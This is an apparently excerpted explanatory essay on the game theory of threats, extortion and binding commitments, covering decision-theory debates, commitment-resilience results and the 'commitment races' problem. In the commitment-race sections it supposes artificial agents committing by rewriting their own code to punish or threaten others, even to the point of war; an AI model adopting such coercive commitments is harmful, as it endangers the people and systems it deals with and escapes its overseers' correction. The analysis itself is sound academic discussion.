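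In a later forum discussion of threats, one participant took a stricter view, comparing a threatener who no longer reacts to anyone to a boulder rolling towards you. It makes sense to get out of the way of a natural boulder. But if someone became a boulder because they expected people in general to move, he considered that a threat, even if they had never thought about you in particular. Treating it as a threat is a reasonable policy for a whole population to adopt in advance, but it is much less attractive to one person who faces such a threatener after everyone else has shown that people move.

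The difficulty disappears if spite spread for a reason unrelated to extortion, such as helping Blair's ancestors defend their food. Spite would then exist however the targets of extortion behaved, so her demand is an offer under the test on either supposition.

Instead of changing her own preferences, Blair could hire someone who is already spiteful. Schelling says that extortionists commonly use thugs and sadists as collectors because such people make the threat of punishment believable, even if the employer would shrink from carrying it out or find it unprofitable. Delegation can help in other games too. In one of his examples, a player who moves second gets 1. If he irrevocably hands his move to someone whose own payoffs make one response best whatever the opponent does, the opponent's best choice becomes the one the player wanted, and the player gets 5. Even if he has to give his stand-in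 2 of that, he keeps 3. The theorem of Heifetz and colleagues also applies to delegation, since a player can benefit from hiring someone with a disposition instead of acquiring it.

If we apply the test to the hired sadist, Victor's baseline is −10, because the sadist would hurt him whether or not he would ever pay. If we apply it to Blair, the baseline is 0, because she wouldn't have sent the sadist to a man who never pays. The second baseline is the useful one, because Blair is the one Victor's reputation can influence. Another participant in the forum discussion likewise argued that the relevant agent in the case of a boulder is whoever sent it.

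The stand-in can also be software. *Game Manipulators* describes research finding that people who let learning algorithms play auctions and other games for them often have an incentive to misreport their preferences to their own algorithms. Blair could similarly tell her negotiating software that she enjoys harming people who refuse. The software would have these preferences from the start, but only because Blair hoped that Victor would pay.

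A threatener can also change herself without it making a difference. Suppose Blair takes a drug on Wednesday to make herself spiteful, but an illness would have made her spiteful by Friday anyway. If she had believed that Victor would never pay, she wouldn't have taken the drug, but she would still have been spiteful when they met. So the baseline is −10, and her demand counts as an offer. The same is true if she trained herself to enjoy hurting people because it made her a better boxer, and only later thought of Victor.

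In the drug case, Blair intended to extort Victor, and most people would blame her for it. But a reputation for refusing wouldn't have protected him. Even if he discovers that she changed herself to get his money, he also has to know what she would have wanted if she hadn't, and she can always claim that she would have wanted the same thing.

### The lender and the house

Another forum commenter suggested a rule that doesn't require looking into anyone's history. Under this rule, a statement isn't a threat if carrying it out would leave the speaker no worse off than never having made it. The commenter warned that people who ignore threats without making this exception will also ignore a bank that says it will repossess their house if they don't pay the mortgage.

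The rule correctly excuses the bank, which would rather have the house than an unpaid debt. But it also excuses Blair once she has become spiteful, because she then gains 1 by harming Victor. A reply fixed this by requiring that the speaker be acting in her own interest and not to make you do something, and that this interest not come from someone having changed themselves to influence you.

The same participant applied this to rent. A tenant should pay if the landlord would otherwise evict him to make room for someone who will, provided he is sure she hasn't modified herself to make it look that way. Suppose instead that no one else wants the flat, and that an eviction would leave the landlord worse off by 1 and the tenant worse off by 10. If she makes herself enjoy evictions and then demands 4 more than the agreed rent, her demand is the same as Blair's.

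The bank example also shows how going back in time can give the wrong answer. Suppose Victor borrows 100 to buy a house that is worth 120 to him, and agrees to repay 110. He expects to gain 10. After he has repaid 50, the house unexpectedly loses value. It is worth 90 to him and would sell for 60, which is what he still owes. If he keeps paying, he ends up 20 worse off than if he had never borrowed. If he stops, the bank takes the house, and he ends up 50 worse off.

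If the bank now came to believe that he would never pay again, it would take the house, so his baseline is −50 and paying is an improvement. But if the bank had believed from the start that he would never pay, it wouldn't have lent him anything, so his baseline would be 0. Both of his options are worse than 0, so an ordinary mortgage seems to have become a threat.

The mistake is comparing Victor's baseline from before the loan with his options after the house lost value. When he signed, he could expect to gain 10 if the bank believed he would pay and 0 if it believed he never would, so the loan was an offer. A reputation for never paying would have kept him from getting a loan he wanted. Before Blair became spiteful, Victor could expect −4 if she believed he would pay and 0 if she believed he never would, so her demand is still a threat.

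## When does a commitment to refuse protect the target?

Victor can bind himself in the same way as Blair. Without a commitment of his own, he pays once she has left her deposit, because −4 is better than −10. Suppose he first leaves 7 with a friend, who will keep the money if he ever pays an extortionist. Paying Blair would then cost him 11 in all, so he will refuse. Any deposit above 6 would have the same effect. If Blair learns of his commitment before she makes hers, she can expect −1 from a threat that she would have to carry out and 0 from leaving him alone, so she leaves him alone and his commitment costs him nothing.

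As before, Victor's refusal keeps Blair away only if she expects it, either because she knows about the deposit or because she predicts his refusal in some other way. She must also still be free to change her plans. If she has already committed herself to threatening every shop on the street, learning about Victor's deposit won't stop her. And some threats don't come from anyone who weighs up a particular target. A forum commenter looking for everyday uses of refusal thought of online mobs that punish people for stating unwelcome facts, and doubted that one person's policy could discourage them.

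A commitment to refuse protects Victor only if carrying out the threat would also leave Blair worse off than never having made it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that carrying out a threat can make the threatener's later threats more credible and win her respect, as it may for a gangster or a school bully. If punishing Victor earned Blair a reputation worth 1.5, she would gain 0.5 overall, and his refusal wouldn't deter her. The author expects such effects to hurt the threatener more often than they help, but says this is far from clear.

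A commitment to refuse can be worthwhile even if it doesn't deter every threat. Suppose Blair always threatens people who pay, but a reputation for refusing keeps her away with probability *d*. Victor then loses 10(1 − *d*) on average by being a refuser and 4 by being a payer, so refusing is better if *d* is above 0.6. If the harm were 100 instead of 10, *d* would have to be above 0.96. A reputation that deters often enough to justify refusing small threats may therefore not justify refusing very large ones.

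### Refusing most of the time

Victor can also deter Blair without always refusing. By the earlier calculation, if he pays with probability *p*, a threat that she must carry out when he refuses earns her 5*p* − 1 on average, so any *p* below 1/5 deters her. If he pays 19% of the time and Blair threatens him by mistake, he loses 8.86 on average, instead of the 10 he would lose by always refusing.

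The saving is small because Blair loses so little by doing the harm. If she lost 16, her average would be 20*p* − 16, and Victor could pay almost 80% of the time without making the threat worthwhile. His average loss from a mistaken threat would then be a little over 5. The more someone would lose by carrying out a threat, the more often the target can give in without making it worthwhile.

However, Victor can't pay 19% of the time to everyone who asks. If Blair hasn't committed herself to carrying out the threat, she can walk away after a refusal, so she risks nothing and collects 0.76 on average. He should refuse bluffers every time. If she commits to only a 40% risk of harm, he has to pay less than one time in eleven. He also needs a way to commit himself to following the dice, because once he has received the threat, paying leaves him 6 better off than refusing, whatever the dice show.

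Another policy described on the forum is to estimate the threatener's gain and then cancel it, for example by telling her acquaintances about the blackmail. Victor might pay the 4 and then cost Blair 5 in lost business. If she foresees this, she has no reason to threaten him. If she doesn't, he loses 4 plus the cost of retaliating, a total that may be much less than 10. But the possibility of retaliation gives her a reason to demand his silence as well as his money, so he would have to commit to retaliating too.

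### Unfair offers

The same reasoning applies to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who will accept anything can expect very little from a proposer who knows it. She can do better by rejecting every offer below $5, since the proposer then does best by offering $5. But if someone offers her $4 anyway, she gets nothing.

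Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and artificial intelligence, described a less wasteful rule in a serialized story. The responder refuses unfair offers just often enough that the proposer would have earned more by being fair. If the proposer wants to keep $6, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so he averages slightly less than the $5 he would get from a fair split.

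| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability just under | Proposer's average, just under | Responder's average, just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 5/6 | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 5/7 | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 5/8 | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 5/9 | $5 | $0.56 |

Under this rule, two people who honestly disagree about what is fair can still make a deal most of the time. A commenter suggested a simpler rule, in which the responder's probability of accepting an offer equals the share of the money offered, so an offer of 40% is accepted with probability 40%. This also makes an even split the proposer's best choice, but the responder then rejects even splits half the time.

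A later forum post extends Yudkowsky's rule to games in general. Each player works out a fair outcome and tries to agree on it. If the other player insists on more, you give in with a probability that leaves that player slightly worse off on average than the fair outcome would. In the post's version of chicken, two drivers can toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each on average. A driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other one swerves and −100 if they crash. If you swerve 97% of the time, the stubborn driver averages 1.85, so he would have done better with the coin. You crash 3% of the time, but if you never swerved, you would crash every time.

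Blair's fair outcome is presumably 0, so for her the rule gives the same limit of 1/5 as before. But Victor needs to know her payoffs to calculate the limit. If he knows nothing about them, the post advises him to refuse outright.

The rule also needs a fair outcome to start from, and it works just as well with a greedy one. Suppose the responder believes that she deserves $8 of the $10. She will then accept an even split less than 2/5 of the time, so that the proposer averages less than the $2 she considers fair. One commenter asked whether people should revise their idea of fairness when others keep rejecting it. Revising it would let stubborn people exploit them, but the commenter feared that if they didn't, complicated negotiations could go almost as badly as if nobody ever gave in. The post's author thought that adults generally shouldn't revise it, and certainly not towards anything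 lopsided.

### Is a refusal a threat?

A responder who announces she will reject anything below half is promising to hurt herself and the proposer to change what he does. That fits the common definition of a threat as a conditional plan to harm both sides. Victor's deposit seems to fit it too, because it commits him to losing 10 and costing Blair 1 when he could have paid 4.

In a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's story, one commenter replied that "threat" there has a more precise meaning, which seems to be an attempt to get more than well-coordinated rational players could, at other people's expense. Insisting on half doesn't count, because it still allows the even split. But the commenter considered it a borderline case, since a small change in the game could turn such a rigid demand into a threat. To the commenter, rejecting unfair offers only as often as necessary seemed safer.

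Another participant pointed out that even the flexible rule is a threat by the ordinary definition, since accepting a 6–4 split less than 5/6 of the time hurts both players compared with always accepting it. Yudkowsky must therefore mean something by "threat" that excludes fair demands. This seems right, so we can't use his concept of a threat to find out what is fair.

Even if the responder has already changed her own preferences and is only reporting what she wants, the proposer could change his too. Both would then get nothing, as with the two agents splitting $100.

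The unresponsive-target test doesn't settle the matter either. To apply it to Victor's refusal, we treat Blair as the target. If Victor believed that she would always threaten him and always punish a refusal, he would pay, and she would get 4. Because he has committed to refusing, she can get only 0 or −1. So his commitment counts as a threat against her if we try every constant action, as we did for Victor. Her demand is also a threat against him, so they are in the same position as the firefighters' union and the city.

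We can still distinguish them by imagining each player without the other, as in Frankfurt's subtraction baseline. Without Victor, Blair would have 0, and she can still get 0 by leaving him alone. Without Blair, Victor would also have 0, but once she has bound herself and made her demand, he can get only −4 or −10. His refusal deprives her only of the chance to take his money.

This doesn't help in the ultimatum game, where neither player gets anything without the other. A proposer who insists on keeping $9 and a responder who insists on getting $5 each leave the other player better off than if they had never met. To favour the responder, we need a reason to think an even split is fair. In one example from the discussion, two people have done equal work to obtain something worth 10, which most people would accept as a reason. If one had done twice as much work, they could easily disagree about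 the right split, and each could accuse the other of making threats.

### Refusing after the threat has arrived

Suppose Victor has no deposit, and Blair has already bound herself and made her demand. Refusing now costs him 6 more than paying. Suppose also that nobody will ever hear what he did, so refusing can't protect his reputation.

Nesov thought refusing was worth the loss because it makes such situations less likely, but as Armstrong pointed out, Blair could defend punishing a refusal the same way. Nesov replied that a blackmailer also controls what happens in the other situations, whereas the victim can affect only how likely they are. Blair decides whether to make the demand and what to do after a refusal. If she makes no demand, Victor gets 0 and has nothing to decide. Blair and Victor do differ in this way, but that doesn't explain why Victor should stand firm and Blair should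 back down.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a fuller argument for refusing. In one of its cases, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts people perfectly and runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

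According to both standard decision theories, the victim should pay. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory judges it by how good the news would be if you learned you had done it. Once the program is running, the victim loses $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing on either theory. But followers of both theories would have paid beforehand to bind themselves to refuse.

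In functional decision theory, a decision is the output of a procedure that other people may also work through when they predict you. The victim therefore compares what would happen if this procedure led her to pay with what would happen if it led her to refuse. A blackmailer who foresees that she will pay runs the program and gets $1,000, while one who foresees that she will refuse never runs it. So she refuses, even with the letter in her hand. She needs no deposit to bind her, because she already does what she would have wanted to commit to in advance.

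A commitment to refuse still works if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers. A policy of refusing then costs the victim $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 cost of paying, so the victim refuses. Above an error rate of 0.1%, the victim should pay. (The paper gives the figure as 0.011% in an example where the victim pays, which must be a misprint for 0.11%.) In our example the limit is much higher, at 40%, because the harm is only two and a half times the payment.

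Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a demand that merely looks like blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, writes to her asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if the house is sound and she will pay, or if it has termites and she won't. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because payment would be proof that the house is sound. But paying has no effect on the termites. People who pay have termites just as often as people who don't, and they also lose $1,000 whenever the house is sound. Causal and functional decision theory both recommend throwing the letter away.

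### Is it irrational to refuse?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, says refusing would be insane in some blackmail cases. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a single payment of $1 would keep it secret. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you are certain you will never be in this position again. People who refuse may seldom get blackmailed, but Schwarz doesn't see why that matters now: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

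The small payment makes refusing look absurd, but it also makes functional decision theory less likely to recommend refusing. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. If the blackmailer is less accurate, the theory also recommends paying. Schwarz's objection still applies to the rare blackmailer who is that accurate, and he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

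Some defenders of refusal reply that a refuser would never be in this situation. A commenter under *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* complains that critics of the winning choice usually rely on imagining worlds with zero probability. This is a good reply if the blackmailer never makes mistakes, but it doesn't work against Schwarz's example, where the blackmailer sometimes does and a few refusers are ruined over $1.

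Another defender suggested that when you seem to be facing the blackmailer, you might be a hypothetical version of yourself whose choice she is predicting. If so, refusing would keep the real you from getting the letter. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

Schwarz also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what it means for a decision theory to do well. Those who pay do better among people who have received the demand, but refusers do better among everyone who might have received it, if the predictions are accurate enough. Schwarz accepts both claims but thinks a theory should do well across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Yudkowsky and Soares want to count how often a theory's followers get into trouble in the first place. They limit this to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends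 only on what people do in the problem and not on which theory they follow, though they admit they can't yet define fairness precisely.

Schwarz would protect people from blackmail by changing what they want. If Victor is so proud that paying would feel as bad as losing another 7, he will refuse, and if Blair knows this, she will leave him alone. Causal decision theory then recommends refusing, without any changes to the theory.

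*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (William MacAskill, 2019) gives an even harsher case. You must take one of two boxes. The right one costs $100, and the left one is free. A predictor, now long dead, put a bomb in the left box if she predicted that you would take the right one, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take the left. Her predictions fail only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take the right box, so there is a bomb in the left. Under functional decision theory, you should still take the left box and burn to death, because people with that policy almost always save $100. MacAskill thinks this breaks the basic rule that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one.

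Abram Demski, a researcher who defends this family of theories, replied that we should judge a policy by the chances you faced before you learned anything. The left box might have been empty in the story, so he thinks we have to count that possibility. He also wants anyone who describes a decision problem to say how people would come to face it. This standard is consistent, but MacAskill rejects it because you have read the note and know where the bomb is.

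MacAskill prefers to judge acts and dispositions separately. On his view, Victor may be right to become someone who refuses threats, even though refusing is the wrong act once Blair has threatened him. This seems to describe the situation well, but it doesn't let Victor both deter threats and avoid the harm of refusing one. If he pays when the demand arrives, he wasn't really a refuser, and a good predictor would have known that.

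MacAskill also objects that people can often predict a choice without following the reasoning behind it, and this objection matters more for ordinary threats. Blair may expect Victor to pay because most shopkeepers on his street do. Her prediction then doesn't depend on how he makes his decision, so he should pay, on the most natural reading of functional decision theory. The argument for refusing in secret works only if Blair has studied Victor himself or people who reason as he does.

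*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) tries to end the dispute by separating what is rational from what you should commit to. Its author says everyone agrees that you should commit to refusing before a near-perfect predictor decides whether to blackmail you, provided that making the threat costs him something. Because we can't foresee every such case, the author recommends making a general commitment, as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. People who keep this commitment will act as functional decision theory recommends, but they can still admit, when the bomb goes off or the secret comes out, that they are making an irrational choice.

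This removes much of the disagreement, though the author doubts that it is the whole truth and admits we don't know whether people could keep such a commitment with their lives at stake. It also doesn't explain why only Victor should make a commitment. Blair can equally resolve to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and if targets give in to people who never back down, that includes harming everyone who refuses her.

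## What if the threatener commits to ignore refusals?

Refusing protects Victor only if Blair considers his refusal before she makes her demand. A commenter under Nesov's post, benelliott, noticed that she could adopt a policy of deciding whom to threaten without considering whether they will pay. If everyone knew that blackmailers behaved this way, benelliott argued, "don't pay blackmailers" would stop working, because refusing wouldn't deter any of them.

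If Blair commits to ignoring refusals, she is as unresponsive to incentives as the Victor she imagines in the test. She makes her demand of everyone on the street and harms everyone who refuses, so a Victor who has committed to refusing gets −10 instead of 0.

benelliott had first suggested refusing only those blackmailers who can predict you accurately, since the others can't take your refusal into account. But a good predictor could pretend to be a bad one. By ignoring refusals, Blair gets the advantage of being a bad predictor without having to pretend. benelliott's example of a similar strategy in nature is the poison arrow frog, whose poison does it no direct good and only hurts the animals that eat it. A frog can't hold its poison back from a predator that was always going to bite.

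The policy slightly reduces Blair's profit. Suppose she has 100 targets and knows that 10 of them will refuse. If she threatens everyone, she collects 360 and loses 10 on the refusers, for a profit of 350. If she quietly skips the refusers, she makes 360, so she has a small reason to cheat on her policy. But if her targets found out that she skips refusers, they would all have a reason to become refusers, and she would make nothing. She needs some way to bind herself, such as a deposit that she loses if she ever skips anyone.

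As with Blair's inherited spite, whether her demand is a threat or an offer depends on what we suppose she believed. If she believed that nobody would ever pay, she would not have adopted the policy, so the demand is a threat. If she believed this only about Victor, she would still have adopted the policy because the other 99 might pay, so the demand is an offer.

### Choosing without seeing the other's choice

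Suppose Blair and Victor each choose a policy without seeing the other's. Blair either always threatens Victor and harms him if he refuses, or never threatens him. Victor either pays when threatened or refuses. Blair's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Victor pays | Victor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Blair threatens regardless | 4, −4 | −1, −10 |
| Blair never threatens | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This game has two kinds of Nash equilibrium. In the first, Blair threatens and Victor pays, since she would lose 4 by not threatening and he would lose another 6 by refusing. In the second, Blair never threatens and Victor would refuse if she did, since a threat would get her −1 and he can't do better than 0. As before, he could also pay up to a fifth of the time without making a threat profitable for her.

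The peaceful equilibrium is fragile because refusing is weakly dominated, which means that paying is never worse for Victor and is sometimes better. If Blair never threatens him, he gets 0 with either policy. If she does threaten him, he saves 6 by paying. So if he thinks there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that she will threaten him regardless, he should pay. If she expects him to reason like this, she will threaten him.

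Refusing makes sense again if Blair can see or predict Victor's policy. She can then threaten him only if he will pay, which gets her 4 from a payer and 0 from a refuser. If she does this, Victor gets 0 by refusing and −4 by paying. Threatening regardless is then weakly dominated for Blair, because threatening only payers gets her the same 4 from them without losing 1 on refusers. Each player's stubborn policy is a mistake unless the other player can see it and adapt to it.

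The outcome therefore depends on whether Blair or Victor learns of the other's commitment before making their own. If Blair hasn't yet committed when she learns that Victor has committed to refusing, she leaves him alone. If Victor hasn't yet committed when he learns that Blair has committed to ignoring refusals, he pays. If both commit without knowing of the other's commitment, she gets −1 and he gets −10. Committing on Monday doesn't help Blair if Victor commits on Tuesday and hears about her commitment on Wednesday.

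One forum commenter concluded that no abstract argument can prove that commitments protect people from blackmail, because the same argument with the roles swapped would prove that commitments protect blackmailers. That seems right for any argument that relies only on the power to commit. An argument that favours Victor has to use something else about the situation, such as who can see whom.

### When a second commitment changes the game

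Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study what happens when players make irrevocable commitments one after another. Each commitment can depend on what the other players commit to. Smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain and that their creators can't stop, come close to such commitments.

They illustrate the problem with the letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate should deter an enemy who knows about it. But suppose the enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letters order retaliation. The prime minister can either provoke an attack or leave the country without a deterrent. The enemy has done what Blair does when she commits to punishing refusal.

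Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient to a given number of commitments if giving that many players the power to commit, in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. They find the equilibria by backward induction. Blair's demand isn't resilient to even one commitment, since both players get 0 when neither can commit and Blair gets 4 when only she can.

Some games can withstand one commitment but not two. In an example from the paper, retold here with names, Ann hands a decision to either Ben or Carl. The payoffs below keep the paper's order of preferences.

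| Who decides, and what they choose | Ann | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben shares | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben gives in to Ann | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Carl is mild | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Carl is harsh | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With no commitments, Ben would share and Carl would be harsh, so Ann chooses Ben and gets 2. Giving one player the power to commit changes nothing, because Ben and Carl already have their best outcome and Ann already moves first.

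Now let Ann commit first and Ben second. Ann commits to choosing Carl unless Ben commits to giving in. If Ben doesn't give in, Carl will be harsh and Ben will get 0, so Ben gives in and gets 1, while Ann gets 3. Ann's threat works only because Ben can commit. Otherwise, he would go back to sharing as soon as she handed him the decision.

Carl loses more than anyone, and he can stop Ann by committing, before she does, to being mild if she makes her threat. Ben would then get 2 by defying her and only 1 by giving in. Ann's threat would leave her with 1 instead of 2, so she doesn't make it.

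The same promise fails if Carl commits last. By then Ben has either complied or refused. If he has refused, Ann will choose Carl. Carl gets 2 by being harsh and 1 by being mild, so he won't commit to being mild. Committing at this point is no different from making the final move. Ben knows this and gives in to Ann before Carl has a turn. To make sure he does, Ann demands that Ben commit to giving in regardless of what Carl does afterwards.

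Landis and Schwartzbach prove a general version of this result. If some group of players can upset a game by making commitments, giving one more player the last commitment may change the outcome, but it won't make the game resilient.

They also find the problem in a published design for online sales. The buyer and seller each leave a deposit, and a buyer who falsely claims to have received the wrong item loses his. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 4 and his deposit is 3. He should gain 6. But if both can commit and the seller goes first, she can threaten to send the wrong item unless he commits to disputing the right item. If he complies, he loses his deposit and gains only 3. If he defies her, he gets a refund and gains 0. The seller earns nothing extra, so the attack assumes she likes to hurt the buyer when it costs her nothing. A rival design, in which an outside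 judge settles disputes, is resilient.

### Commitments that respond to commitments

Ann and Carl both make conditional commitments, which depend on what someone else has committed to. Such commitments can easily contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise an item for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements.

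Their solution makes each commitment respond to the other player's commitment instead of the resulting action. A shop's advertisement must then set a definite price for every advertisement the other shop might place. In another of their examples, a divorcing couple can hire tough or flexible lawyers. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching, even though each would have done better by being aggressive if they had represented themselves.

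Kalai and colleagues prove that, in any finite two-player game, a suitable set of conditional commitments can support every achievable pair of average payoffs in which each player gets at least as much as the other can hold them down to. A player can also decline to commit, and the other player's commitments can't depend on what that player then chooses.

In the table for Blair and Victor, Victor can hold Blair down to 0 by refusing, and Blair can hold Victor down to −4 by threatening. So conditional commitments can support an equilibrium with no threats, one where Victor always pays, and one where they toss a coin and Blair averages 2 and Victor −2. They can also support some equilibria where Blair occasionally does the harm. Conditional commitments make it possible to avoid a fight, but they don't determine who gets the money. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, players need a great deal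 of coordination to choose among so many equilibria.

Players must also be able to see each other's commitments. Kalai and colleagues note that economists disagree about how much hidden commitments can achieve. Even visible commitments may not be enough if players have private information, such as how much a refusal would hurt them. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach by letting players commit to revealing such information if certain conditions are met, and describes circumstances in which they can avoid wasteful outcomes.

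Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, use a simpler arrangement for software agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees everyone's proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If they all commit, the plan binds them, and otherwise each does as it likes.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and to defect whenever a plan fell through. In a game where one player could gain 2 only when the other lost 1, agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma when agents can propose and commit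 to plans. To steer agents away from such results, they add a training penalty for proposals that leave any agent worse off than it would be if the agents acted independently.

Blair couldn't extort Victor with this arrangement alone. If she proposed that he pay her 4, he could decline, and she would then rather walk away than harm him. Her deposit works because she can make it without his consent. So an arrangement that binds people only by agreement protects Victor unless Blair has another way to commit.

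### The race to commit

If the first visible commitment wins, both sides have a reason to commit quickly. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes this danger for "consequentialists", by which he means agents that care only about the expected consequences of their choices. Such agents give in to anyone who has already made refusal bad enough for them, and they threaten anyone they expect to give in. They therefore want to commit before they learn what the other side has committed to.

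A small example shows why this is a trap. Suppose Blair and Victor each choose on Monday whether to commit or wait, without seeing the other's choice. If only one commits, the other finds out and adapts. If both wait, each has an even chance of committing first on Tuesday, and the average payoff is 2 for Blair and −2 for Victor.

| | Victor commits to refusing on Monday | Victor waits |
|---|---|---|
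| Blair commits to ignoring refusals on Monday | −1, −10 | 4, −4 |
| Blair waits | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

If Victor expects Blair to wait, he should commit, because that raises his payoff from −2 to 0. If Blair expects Victor to wait, she should commit too, because that raises hers from 2 to 4. When neither knows what the other will do, Victor should commit if he thinks the chance that Blair has committed is below 1/4, and Blair should commit if she thinks the chance that Victor has is below 2/3. There is an equilibrium in which Blair commits with probability 1/4 and Victor with probability 2/3. In that equilibrium, they both commit one time in six, and Blair averages about 0.67 while Victor averages −2.5. Both would do better if they agreed to wait until Tuesday.

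Kokotajlo calls an agent "early" if it commits before it has learned, or worked out, what the other will do, regardless of clock time. Thinking about an opponent can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage, because if it discovers that the opponent has already committed, it may feel bound to give in. But if it stops thinking too soon, it may commit to something foolish. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how badly this would have gone if she could have made binding commitments.

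Agents can end up in conflict even if they only want to protect themselves. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial agents each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different formulas for a fair bargain, and each treats a demand for more than its own formula allows as bullying. When they meet years later, they go to war. He thinks artificial agents may be more prone to such conflict than people because they could commit by altering their own code, though he isn't certain that it is a big problem.

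### Can anyone avoid the race?

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky said that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to someone who seems committed. He proposed using his rule for unfair offers, which is to accept them just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. But Victor still suffers if Blair commits without knowing that Victor follows this rule. The rule also requires both sides to have similar ideas of what is fair. Wei Dai, who has worked on these decision theories since 2009, said he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a general theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic problem he couldn't solve.

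Another commenter suggested that Victor avoid finding out whether Blair has committed, so that her commitment can't influence him. A driver in a game of chicken can throw away the steering wheel to make the other swerve, but this doesn't work if the other driver is wearing a blindfold. Kokotajlo answered that wearing a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, and that the first driver can still see the blindfolded one. Blair will leave a blindfolded Victor alone if she sees that he is going to refuse, but if she has already committed, the blindfold only keeps him from finding out in time to pay.

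Agents could also leave themselves a way out of their commitments. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned about its situation. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes that such an agent should reconsider if it discovers a possibility it hadn't thought of. Suppose Victor committed to refusing without imagining a Blair who ignores refusals. When he meets one, he asks what he would have committed to if he had thought of her at the start. In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader objected that a commitment loses some of its value if the agent can revoke it. The reply was that the agent loses nothing on average, judged by the standards it would have used if it had known from the start about every possibility it knows about now.

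This answers the objection from the agent's point of view, but Blair may still take advantage of it. If she knows Victor will reconsider when he meets someone who ignores refusals, she has a reason to start ignoring them. He can avoid this by asking what policy would have been best given that paying such people encourages more of them, but then he may have to refuse and lose 10. Kokotajlo also doubted that the proposal solves the whole problem. An agent still has to decide how long to think about what other agents will do, and it could already be thinking too much.

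*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) was more optimistic about artificial superintelligence, arguing that each side could commit to claiming no more than a fair share before examining the other's commitments. Within days, its author added a note about a possibly fatal flaw. One side might make an exception for opponents who committed to an ultimatum before they could have known about the exception. This is tempting because giving in to such an opponent avoids a fight and doesn't seem to reward her for exploiting you. But if Blair suspects that Victor has made this exception, she can qualify for it by committing early and avoiding learning anything about him. The author now claims only that the method might keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from becoming a disaster.

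Another forum proposal lets only the side that knows it is second make a conditional commitment. If everyone expects the second side to adapt, the two sides' commitments never conflict. However, this rewards whoever commits first, and the first commitments may be made with almost no thought. Blair and Victor would avoid the payoffs of −1 and −10, but Victor would still pay whenever Blair committed first.

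A shared idea of fairness would remove much of the reason to race, since neither side could gain by committing to more than its share. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) reports finding no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would arrive at compatible ideas of fairness. Kokotajlo has since become somewhat more hopeful because he thinks most real agents, human or artificial, probably won't be pure consequentialists. People and societies have long had ways of resisting exploitation, and an agent that expects such resistance has less reason to commit to bullying.

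## What should a target do when it cannot tell whether the threatener responds?

When Blair makes her demand, Victor may not know whether she has committed herself to doing the harm if he refuses or would walk away. Game theorists call these her possible "types". Suppose she is the committed type with probability *q* and the responsive type otherwise. Victor then loses 10*q* on average if he refuses and 4 if he pays, so in a single encounter he should refuse if *q* is below 0.4.

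This is the same limit as for a threat that carries a known risk of harm, except that the risk now comes from Victor's ignorance about Blair. Ellsberg called it the "critical risk". It equals what the target would lose by complying divided by what he would lose if the threat were carried out, with both losses measured from the outcome in which he refuses and nothing happens to him. In an example from Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, the target loses 20 if he complies and 100 if he resists and the threat is carried out, so the critical risk is 1/5.

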